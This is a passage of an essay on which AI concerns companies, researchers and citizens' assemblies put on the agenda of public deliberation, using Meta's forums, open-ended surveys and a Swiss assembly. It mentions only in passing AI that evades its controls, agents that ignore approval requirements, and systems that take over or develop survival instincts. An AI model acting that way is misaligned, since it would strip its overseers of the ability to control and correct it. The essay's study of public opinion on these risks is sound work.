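Technology companies also commission public deliberations. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned. Meta has gone furthest in making them a regular programme, called Community Forums. BIT, a behavioural research company that works with Meta on the forums, argues that they are practical and produce recommendations a company can act on.

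Meta held its forum on generative AI on 28 and 29 October 2023, the weekend before the Bletchley summit. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta chose and where it has many users. Another 1,108 people formed a control group. The forum was a deliberative poll, in which participants answered a survey, discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts, then answered a second survey. Stanford's online platform moderated the discussions and moved each group through the agenda.

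That agenda consisted of 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. Participants considered which sources a chatbot should rely on, whether it should remember past conversations, how human it should seem, whether it may offend people, and whether users may have romantic relationships with it. The table gives the percentage in favour of six proposals after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
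|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Be as humanlike as possible even if the user is not informed | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |
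| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Participants would accept a great deal as long as users knew about it and had some control, but they did not accept romance. These answers are useful to a company designing a chatbot. The effect of deliberation is somewhat uncertain, because only four of the American shifts on the proposals differed significantly from those in the control group, which did not deliberate.

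None of the 38 proposals concerns whether Meta should train more powerful models, what it should do if a model evades its controls, or how it should stop people from using its models to make weapons. Participants also did not consider whether Meta should publish its models' weights, as it had done with Llama 2 three months earlier.

Some present harms were missing too. The survey included questions about whether people agreed that chatbots repeat biases, threaten privacy, spread false news and weaken students' critical thinking. But no proposal dealt with who should pay when a chatbot harms somebody, whether writers deserve payment for the text that trains it, or how much electricity it may use. No proposal covered job losses either, and although participants raised them, Chang and colleagues mention them only briefly in their conclusion.

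The forum may also have helped create customers. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, and more people in all four countries came to think that AI had a positive impact. Learning about a technology can reasonably have both effects, but a company that sells the technology has an interest in them.

A year later, Meta asked about 1,000 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa about AI agents. *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favoured agents that remember conversations and respond to emotional cues. Meta also promised to disclose more about how it uses the results. That disclosure matters because participants in a company's forum, unlike the English jurors who advised the ICO, cannot look up the final decision in published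 guidance.

### Six companies ask about agents

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 extended the model from one company to six: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll with 503 people in the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits, including the digital rights advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance. The witness problem that Petit and Oleart found in Belgium was therefore less severe in this forum.

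The remit was still commercial. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Participants considered product and policy decisions that involve difficult trade-offs, such as which guardrails and user controls an agent should have. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms to agents that guess them from location or language.

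The forum came close to questions about loss of control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, written by one of the forum's advisers, asks what leeway and limits agents should have when they act for users, and how to weigh oversight against convenience and speed. But a participant who wants to approve every payment is assuming that the agent will wait for approval. Neither Meta nor Stanford reports asking what companies should do about agents that ignore an approval requirement, or whether some agents are too capable to release.

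The companies could easily use the answers. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. Others involved have described the purpose as wider acceptance. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026), a paper about a collaboration with the Stanford lab, expresses the hope that its forums will help society towards "AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear". In July 2026, the lab held an invitation-only symposium with industry on the obstacles people face in adopting AI (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Understanding AI Adoption*, 2026). People who study obstacles to adoption will tend to treat fear of AI as something to overcome, whether or not the fear is justified.

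When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025) announced an earlier symposium on agents, it noted that some people see the dangers as immediate and serious, while others think these worries are exaggerated or premature. Stanford CDDRL has also warned that ordinary people's ethical concerns may lose out to competition and profit. It presents the forums as a way to prevent this, but they can do so only for concerns that the companies agree to put on the agenda.

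### Does an economic stake make the difference?

Meta and Microsoft decide how capable to make their models and when to release them, so they cannot say, as regulators and cities can, that they have no power over the most advanced AI. If commissioners chose questions based on what they had the power to decide, these two companies would have had good reason to ask about catastrophic risk. Their economic interests help to explain why they asked about user controls instead. But the staff who organise a forum may work on products and have no say over training new models, and some may sincerely think catastrophic risk is too unlikely to discuss.

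Two polls run by the same Stanford lab suggest how a commercial sponsor changes the agenda. In October 2025, a month before the Industry-Wide Forum, the lab held its poll on Colorado's AI law, in which participants discussed the legal duties of companies. In the companies' own forum, participants discussed how agents should behave and what controls users should have. The polls also had different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that an economic stake takes the harder questions about present harms off the agenda. Such a stake does not explain why extinction was missing from both polls and from the Australian health jury, whose organisers had no AI to sell.

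AI companies do sometimes address catastrophic risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, and OpenAI took part in a survey about which AI risks concern the public, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to suppress the subject.

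## What people raise when the agenda is open

In most public deliberations on AI, participants have worked on a question that somebody else wrote. In the survey that OpenAI took part in, respondents could also add their own concerns and vote on one another's. Other researchers have asked people to describe their worries about AI in their own words. These studies are the best available evidence of what people would put on an agenda they wrote themselves.

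In three open-ended studies from 2025 and 2026, between 7% and 20% of people brought up loss of control, extinction or a similar danger. Pollsters get much higher figures when they name such a danger and ask about it directly. For example, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers asked.

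### Three ways to ask

Researchers can ask a general question, such as how someone feels about AI, and see which concerns come up unprompted. They can also name a danger and ask people to rate how worried they are about it, or show people a list of concerns and let them add to it. Adding an item takes some effort, which suggests that the person cares about it, and others can then say whether they agree.

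Suppose a researcher asks an accountant how she feels about AI, and she says she worries about her job and about fake videos. Later, a pollster asks whether she worries that people could lose control of AI, and she says yes. Both answers are honest, but the researcher learns what was on her mind, while the pollster learns how she reacts to an idea she might never have brought up.

Catastrophic risk is likely to rank lower in unprompted answers than in ratings, partly because people talk first about what they have experienced. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with users of its chatbot, Claude. Of those who complained that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, 79% had seen it happen, whereas nobody has seen humanity lose control of AI. People also name only a few concerns in an interview. The Claude users raised 2.3 each on average, so a danger that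 came fourth in someone's mind would probably have gone unmentioned.

In a survey published by Anthropic (2026), 51,993 Americans rated 20 possible harms and could say they were worried about all of them. At least a quarter were worried about each one, including AI "going rogue". Only three harms worried a majority (job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, and misinformation), so between 25% and 50% must have been worried about rogue AI. When Anthropic interviewed Claude users at about the same time, only 6.7% raised anything of the kind. The gap is large, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the Claude users came from all over the world and already liked AI enough to use it.

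Job loss shows a similar gap. Of the Americans who saw it on the list, 64% were worried about it, but only 22% of the Claude users brought it up. A low rate of unprompted mentions is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about a subject.

Researchers may also push ratings up by explaining each danger first. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. Participants read a definition and a short description of each of 16 concerns before rating it. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about every concern except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer.

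A list can hide concerns as well as prompt them. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2012) describe an earlier experiment that asked people what they value in a job. Almost everyone who was shown five possible answers chose one of them, but nearly 60% of those who answered freely gave an answer that was not on the list. If a survey's organisers leave loss of control off their list, most respondents will choose something else, and the results won't show that anything is missing.

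Organizers of a mini-public can use unprompted answers to estimate whether participants will raise a subject themselves, and ratings to estimate whether they would be willing to discuss it if a witness raised it.

### What people volunteer

Three studies measured how many people raise loss of control or extinction without prompting. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,023 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words, and the news site New Space Economy (2025) reported how often each theme came up. In Anthropic's study, a version of Claude asked 80,508 users in December 2025 whether anyone could develop AI in ways that went against what they valued, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. In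 April 2026, an AI interviewer built by the polling company YouGov held 1,184 conversations with Americans about what they would say to the heads of the biggest AI companies.

| Study | Who answered | What the category covers | Share raising it | Share raising jobs | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew survey, from New Space Economy | US adults who rated AI's risks as high | Loss of human control over the technology | 17% | 9% | Pew, which gets most of its money from a charitable trust |
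| Anthropic interviews | Claude users in 159 countries | AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned, or that threatens extinction | 6.7% | 22.3% | Anthropic |
| YouGov interviews | Americans who chose to talk to an AI interviewer | AI that escapes human control, shifts power, becomes a weapon or does large-scale harm | 20% | 29% | YouGov, which names no outside sponsor |

Some of the spread comes from how the categories are defined. YouGov's category is broad enough to include worries about armed drones. YouGov illustrates it with a quote from a man who expects AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, a view that an AI enthusiast might share. Anthropic's category is much narrower, and Anthropic counts weapons under malicious use, along with scams and hacking.

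The questions also prompted different kinds of answers. Anthropic's interviewer had just asked what people would like AI to do for them, so many replied with threats to their own work or thinking. People who imagine addressing the heads of AI companies are more likely to think about where the technology is going. YouGov's interviewer could also ask up to 12 questions, which gave people time to go beyond their first thoughts. Those who raised existential risk returned to it nearly six times on average.

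Pew's 17% applies only to people who rated the risks as high, and amounts to about 10% of everyone in the survey. Even so, loss of control came up almost twice as often as jobs. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk, that a notable share of the open answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The RSA's juror had made the same comparison in 2018. Naming a film is a quick way to describe machines that turn on their makers, but it is hard to tell from the title alone whether people consider this a real danger.

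Bias has featured in many mini-publics, but only 5% of the Claude users raised bias or discrimination, slightly fewer than raised existential risk. Environmental harm was raised by 4%. This suggests that the usual agenda of a mini-public differs from the list that people would draw up unaided. The low figure for bias does not make it less serious, since discrimination falls mainly on minorities and a majority can easily overlook it.

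Two other large studies give no such figure. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the political consultancy and polling firm Slingshot Strategies, reports a poll in which 1,087 American adults spoke their answers into a microphone. Slingshot first asked how they felt about AI. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation. A few people said that even those who build AI don't seem to be in control of it, but Slingshot does not report how many said this, or what share raised loss of control or extinction.

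Existential risk does appear later in the poll, in a question that quotes Elon Musk, who had called AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads. Slingshot asked whether people trusted Musk to manage the risks, and most didn't. Because the question had already mentioned the danger, the replies cannot show who would have raised it unprompted. Answers about AI in warfare also changed with the details Slingshot gave. Respondents mostly opposed it when asked in general terms, but the largest group supported it after hearing that the American military had used AI to identify targets in Iran.

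Slingshot names no sponsor for the poll. Slingshot Strategies' *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* describes how the firm managed the launch of the think tank of that name, which wants regulation to reduce catastrophic risk. That connection is a reason to read the poll's questions carefully, but it does not show that the institute paid for them. Slingshot also published no figure for public fear of extinction, and a pollster who wanted to exaggerate that fear would probably have published one.

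The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reach far more countries. *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds held in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants can explain their views as well as choose answers, but the Project sets the topic of each round, much as others choose the subject for a citizens' jury. The main findings concern trust, emotional support, companionship, children and jobs. 55% thought AI would make good jobs harder to find, and 28% thought it would make them easier to find. The account gives no figure for loss of control or extinction. It also names no funder, although OpenAI hosted the awards for a competition connected with the Dialogues, and an OpenAI researcher was a judge.

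### The 2023 survey with OpenAI

The Collective Intelligence Project gave participants more say over the agenda in June 2023, the month after the extinction statement. Its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI was a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to attend a discussion with some participants and respond to the results. An organisation called One Project provided financial support.

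Participants were given an unfinished sentence about making AI safe for the public, which stopped at "I want to make sure…". A website showed them two possible endings at a time, and they chose the one that mattered more to them, for as many pairs as they liked. They could also write their own endings, which other participants then saw. The organisers supplied 92 endings and participants added 44 that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

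The Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. Eleven were kinds of risk, and four were about how to deal with risks.

| Rank | Category | Type | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | Response | 5 |
| 2 | Understanding | Response | 5 |
| 3 | Governance | Response | 32 |
| 4 | Misuse | Risk | 19 |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | Risk | 12 |
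| 6 | Advanced AI | Risk | 10 |
| 7 | Ecosystem (monopolies, arms races) | Risk | 6 |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | Risk | 14 |
| 9 | Social and economic | Risk | 21 |
| 10 | Legality | Risk | 5 |
| 11 | Ethics and behaviour | Risk | 18 |
| 12 | Cognitive impact | Risk | 3 |
| 13 | Wellbeing | Risk | 4 |
| 14 | Accessibility and who is affected | Risk | 9 |
| 15 | Non-interference (fear of heavy regulation) | Response | 3 |

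"Advanced AI", which covered systems that take over or develop survival instincts, came sixth overall and third among the 11 kinds of risk. It ranked above diversity and inclusion (unequal treatment of different groups) and above social and economic harms (including jobs, inequality and the environment). Participants who had to choose between these concerns evidently took AI takeover seriously.

But the ranking does not show that they would have raised it themselves, because about two-thirds of the statements came from the organisers. The categories are also untidy. Their statement counts add up to 166, so the Project must have counted some of the 136 statements more than once. The most popular statement warned against "over reliance" on something people don't understand, yet the category for AI's effects on people's thinking came twelfth.

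All five of the highest-scoring statements were ones participants had added, although these made up only a third of the total. If authorship made no difference, this would happen about once in 330 surveys. Salganik and Levy, who developed the method, saw something similar when New York's city government used it to collect ideas for a greener city. Residents contributed eight of the ten most popular ideas. The most popular was to ban fracking, a method of drilling for gas, near the city's water supply, whereas officials would have spoken more vaguely of protecting the watershed. People sometimes vote for a familiar idea because someone has put it in ordinary words.

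In their top five additions to the AI survey, participants asked for public understanding, sufficient regulation, controls against hate speech and planned violence, AI that helps people and does not hurt them, and openness about who develops AI and whether anyone is using it for "subversive purposes". None of the five was about extinction or machines taking over, though participants seem to have cared about takeover when they saw it on the list.

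### How a pairwise score works

The survey ran on All Our Ideas, a website built by a research group that Salganik leads at Princeton University, according to All Our Ideas' *About this project*. Salganik and Levy give the formula by which the site calculates each statement's score:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A win is a vote for a statement over the one shown beside it. The score adds one to the wins and two to the total number of contests, so a statement with 34 wins and 64 losses scores 100 × 35/100, or 35. These additions keep a new statement from jumping to the top or bottom after a vote or two. A statement that has won its only contest scores 67 instead of 100, and one that nobody has voted on scores 50. The Project says that the site ranks statements by their ratio of wins to losses, but the score is closer to a winning percentage.

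A score of 35 means roughly that a statement won 35% of its contests, not that 35% of people agree with it. Every vote gives one statement a win and another a loss, so scores tend to centre on 50 whether participants are very worried about everything on the list or hardly worried at all. The method can show that people are more concerned about AI takeover than about inequality, but not how concerned they are about either.

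Salganik and Levy point out two more weaknesses. Someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once, so the result can mostly reflect the most frequent voters even when the sample mirrors the population. The formula also gives the same credit for beating a popular statement as for beating an unpopular one.

Salganik and Levy therefore developed a slower method that estimates how much each person values each statement. If person *j* values statement *a* at θ(*j,a*) and statement *b* at θ(*j,b*), the probability that they choose *a* is Φ(θ(*j,a*) − θ(*j,b*)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the person values both equally. A statement's score is its average probability of being chosen, across all people and rival statements, multiplied by 100. In the two surveys where they compared the methods,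 the scores correlated at about 0.95, so the simple formula is probably a fair guide to how the statements rank.

It protects much less against bad wording. The statement "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" scored 35, the third-lowest of the 136. That seems inconsistent with the good result for advanced AI and with the 66 for a statement asking for sufficient regulation. But the statement doesn't fit the sentence that participants were completing, and read literally, it says that the voter wants to make sure AI models are dangerous. It also combines a claim about danger with a particular remedy, so anyone who accepted the danger but thought nuclear-style controls excessive had a reason to vote against it. Another statement near the bottom, with 37, asked that a language model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with", probably because the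 writer left out a "not".

One statement like this can change a category's rank. In an invented example, two categories have ten statements each. Nine statements in category X score 54 and one badly worded statement scores 35, so the average is 52.1. All ten statements in category Y score 53. Y ranks higher, even though nine of X's ten statements are more popular than any in Y.

One unpopular statement lowers the average more in a small category. In a category of three statements, like the Project's category for cognitive impact, two scores of 54 and one of 35 would average 47.7. In a category of 32, the size of governance, one score of 35 among scores of 54 would lower the average by only about 0.6. The median, or middle score, would be 54 in both cases and would be a safer basis for ranking. The Project did publish the spread of scores for each category alongside the averages. If the nuclear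 statement counted towards advanced AI, that category came sixth in spite of it, and its other statements must have scored higher on average than the category as a whole.

### What moderation and analysis left out

Before the survey, the Project decided to remove additions that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to act on. Its example of the last kind is a participant's view that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL".

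The organisers adopted the rule because they wanted the results to guide the design of evaluations, which are tests of how an AI model behaves, and a test cannot be based on a wish that AI did not exist. But they seem to have applied the rule unevenly. They kept a statement that said to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild", although OpenAI could not repeal regulations either. That statement scored 20, the lowest of all, and the Project used this as evidence for its first finding, that people want regulation. Other participants could not vote on the opposite extreme, the wish that AI did not exist.

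Bachrach and Baratz's test for agenda power requires a concern and a rule that obstructs it, and this case has both. It was a small exercise of power, and the Project described it openly. The participant may not have had catastrophic risk in mind, since people also reject AI because of jobs, art or religion. Still, the rule would have excluded anyone who wanted AI development to stop because they feared extinction, unless they phrased that demand as something a company could do.

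The topic of advanced AI passed moderation but is largely absent from the conclusions. The Project's four main findings concern regulation, good governance, over-reliance and misuse. Its six recommendations are monitoring after release, tests for over-reliance, proof that companies enforce their usage policies, data on how people use AI, better public information, and more forums for public input. None is mainly about AI systems taking over. An appendix suggests testing models for power-seeking behaviour, but OpenAI's printed response focuses on over-reliance, public input and the effects of AI after release.

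The Project built its recommendations around the most popular statements and categories, which may be an innocent explanation for why advanced AI did not get a recommendation of its own. The performance and truthfulness category, which ranked just above it, did not get one either. Still, a reader of the summary would not learn that participants had ranked AI takeover above discrimination and job losses.

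### Does "control" mean loss of control?

One of the six participants who joined the discussion with OpenAI described a future in which AI makes every decision better than people do. Governments and others would then rely on it, which the participant said "will make us lose control over our life". The participant added that this might even be an improvement, but found it frightening.

The Project reported the remark under over-reliance, and it also comes close to describing passive loss of control. The speaker was thinking of governments as well as individuals, and of all decisions, which goes well beyond wanting a doctor to check a scan. But the speaker did not suggest that the AI would act against anyone's wishes or that people could not take the decisions back. The remark could count as catastrophic risk only if the speaker thought the change would be permanent.

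Most everyday talk of controlling AI is further from catastrophe. Two findings, for example, are about a user's power over a product. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% a year earlier. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten people in the sixth round of Global Dialogues preferred AI agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if asking makes the agents slower.

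The two meanings can be hard to separate, as in the Clearer Thinking study, where "ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh of 16 concerns. Travis M. explained it to participants using the examples of software that chooses advertisements and recommends videos, but the explanation ended with humans having less and less control over the future. A participant who gave it the highest rating might have been thinking of either meaning.

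The figures depend heavily on which meaning of catastrophic risk is used. Anthropic counted 6.7% of the Claude users under existential risk and 21.9% under "autonomy and agency", a separate category that covered AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. Counting both as catastrophic risk would raise the share to between 22% and 29%, depending on how many people raised both. That would be too high, because "autonomy and agency" also includes irritation at having to use AI at all. But 6.7% may be too low, since some people in the larger category could have had the same fear as the speaker at the discussion with OpenAI.

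In the Global Dialogues, 37% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, and many of them may find this hopeful rather than frightening. If enough voters felt the same way, governments could hand decisions over to AI with public approval. To find out whether someone is worried about such a handover or about a badly designed app, a facilitator could ask whether people would still be able to change their minds afterwards.

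## Why present harms are easier to turn into recommendations

In a 2025 survey in French-speaking Switzerland, more people were worried about uncontrollable AI than about job losses. A citizens' assembly drawn from the respondents then wrote four proposals on work and none on loss of control. The Swiss records suggest that practical reasons, such as what members could check and whom they could ask to act, mattered at least as much as the reasons psychologists give for why very large or distant dangers might fail to move people.

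### From a survey to 20 proposals

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. It first wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people completed a questionnaire. The table shows the Center's survey results alongside the assembly's later proposals on each subject.

| Possible problem | Very or extremely concerned | What the assembly proposed |
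|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as hacking | 81% | A federal task force against cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for work made by humans |
| Loss of privacy | 65% | Courses on data protection for all ages |
| AI too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | No proposal, but a request in the preamble |
| Job losses | 59% | Four proposals, including a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses |
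| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% | No proposal of its own |

Respondents could also pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy. *AI, good servant, bad master*, the EPFL AI Center's news item about the results, reports that 68% chose data protection, 41% chose ethical guidelines and transparency, and 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. That last option received more than twice as many votes as preventing unemployment. The limit of two choices makes this better evidence of concern than a rating, although "dangerous AI" could also mean a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

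Of the 734 respondents, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40 of them. They met over two weekends in November. On the first day, Marcel Salathé, the Center's co-director, explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and the debate about open models. Two members of the Swiss parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. The next day, the participants heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. They wrote down the issues they thought important and voted on them, which left eight clusters at the end of the first weekend.

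Two weeks later the members reduced the eight clusters to five issues: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from machine ones, and responsible practices. They merged some clusters and dropped one as a separate theme, on the understanding that parts of it could come up under the others. Each of five working groups then took one issue and wrote objectives for it "in operational terms". On the last day, members were to agree on 20 proposals, two for society and two for policymakers under each issue. The EPFL AI Center's French original and the English translation both contain only 19, because there is only one proposal for society under responsible practices.

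None of the 19 proposals deals with loss of control. A new federal office for AI or the independent body that members wanted for auditing ethical compliance could take up the subject, but members asked neither to do so. They came closest in the preamble, where they rejected AI making decisions in their place and called for limits on how far it can decide autonomously. This would cover passive loss of control, but the preamble does not specify who should set the limits or which systems they should apply to. In EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the organisers list "meaningful human control" among the three things the proposals centre on, which is true of the preamble but hardly of the proposals themselves.

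This case is limited as evidence. The published results do not show how the 40 members answered the questionnaire, so they may have been less worried than the rest of the 734 respondents. Only about one in ten of the people invited had replied. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, so some of their concerns may have faded. The organisers do not name the cluster that members dropped as a separate theme, so it may or may not have been loss of control. The expert input was also narrow. The organisers' description of the talks mentions no session on loss of control, and Salathé, whose Center was running the assembly, spoke on both days.

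Catastrophic risk is also easy to leave out of a summary of the results. In their news item, the organisers list concern about hacking, deepfakes and privacy, then write that jobs came next, skipping the 63% who were worried about uncontrollable AI. They may have picked the concerns that matched the proposals. They don't appear to have been hiding this one, since they report a few paragraphs later that 40% made it a policy priority.

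### Personal experience and psychological distance

In the survey, 87% of respondents had used an AI tool, and 34% thought it likely that AI would replace or deeply transform their own job within five years. This kind of experience worries people, but it also helps them write recommendations. A translator who has lost clients to a chatbot can tell the other participants what would have helped her, perhaps a retraining course or six months of income, and that is already most of a proposal. Nobody has lived through a loss of human control over AI, so participants can't say from experience what would have helped.

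Experience explains less well how much people worry. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 participants, who were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones. Yet the Swiss respondents worried more about uncontrollable AI than about bias, which is an immediate risk. The wording probably explains some of the difference, since someone can find an AI system "too powerful" without thinking it threatens everybody's life.

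Psychologists also use the idea of psychological distance. An event seems distant if it is far away in time or space, is unlikely, or happens to people unlike oneself, and people tend to think about distant events abstractly. If distance keeps catastrophic risk out of recommendations, making the danger feel closer should change what people want done about it.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two other unfamiliar risks, in one experiment on cuts to science funding, with 1,007 participants, and another on a cyberattack against satellites, with 894. Participants first answered questions about their own lives, and an AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story. In one example, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funds for training scientists. The participant then continued the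 story for about six minutes, with the system suggesting phrases. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about their own lives scored than each comparison group. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

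| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for action rose substantially only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect there because the subject is less politically divisive. They also asked seven policy questions in the second experiment, instead of the two in the first, so part of the difference may come from the questions. An attack on satellites resembles loss of control over AI more than science funding does, because it is a technical failure that most people have never thought about.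 A personal story might therefore win support for preventing loss of control. However, a vivid story can make an unlikely event feel just as close as a likely one.

Research on climate change gives more reason to doubt that distance is the main obstacle. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead people to do more. The Swiss survey also supports this doubt, because respondents worried about uncontrollable AI without having experienced it.

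### Insensitivity to scale

Another explanation is that people's distress grows more slowly than the number of deaths. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several projects to save people from floods. They gave an average of £13,175 to a project that would save one person in Britain. For five people, they gave £14,860 in total, or £2,972 per person, so the other four lives added less than £1,700. For more than 10,000 people, they gave about £7 per person. The last figure exaggerates the effect because the budget allowed at most about £9 per person, but few participants reached the limit in the smaller projects.

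The same people also lay in a brain scanner and read 200 short headlines about real groups of people in danger. For people in Britain, the response in some brain regions weakened as the number at risk grew, whereas the response to possible losses of money grew with the amount. The sample was small and mostly young adults, and a weaker brain response does not show how someone would vote after four days of discussion.

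In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found that compassion starts to fade at the second victim. They gave 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each and invited them to donate some of it. Those who saw one poor child gave 24.5 kronor on average, and those who saw two gave 21.5. When another group of students only imagined donating, the gap was wider, at 37.7 against 26.3. But the effect isn't dependable, since *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and those about many.

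Insensitivity to scale could help explain why a danger to 8 billion people does not dominate a discussion. It does not explain why such a danger would be left out altogether, because people who are insensitive to scale still care somewhat about a large number of deaths. Assemblies also make recommendations about some present harms that affect millions of people, such as the loss of jobs across a whole economy.

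### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also leave extinction out because they do not regard it as a special kind of disaster, though most think it would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans held this view, and on average the participants felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction.

They then used a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and these participants then judged which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Parfit thought the second was greater, because survivors could rebuild civilisation whereas extinction would end humanity's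 whole future. Anyone who agrees with Parfit considers extinction uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues gave different participants different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth added that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table gives the share who considered extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

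| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one had 855, but the last column is based on only 28 answers to the plain question and 37 to the version with a happy future.

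Most members of the public saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and the death of 80% of humanity than between that and extinction. This makes sense for someone who cares mainly about the victims. In a world of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill only 1.6 billion more. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on immediate death and suffering and tend to neglect the long term. A group of ordinary people would therefore be unlikely to prioritize extinction for its long-term consequences, the reason that persuades many of those who work on it. But a disaster that killed 80% of humanity would also be a catastrophic risk, so neglect of the long term does not explain why a jury would pass over mass death.

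The effect of the reminder is more relevant to organisers. A few sentences about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who considered extinction uniquely bad, so a witness who mentioned the long term could change how an assembly saw the subject.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. But when they had another 251 Americans rank eight issues on a government's agenda, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. These were different people, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that many will agree that extinction matters most until they compare it with other issues.

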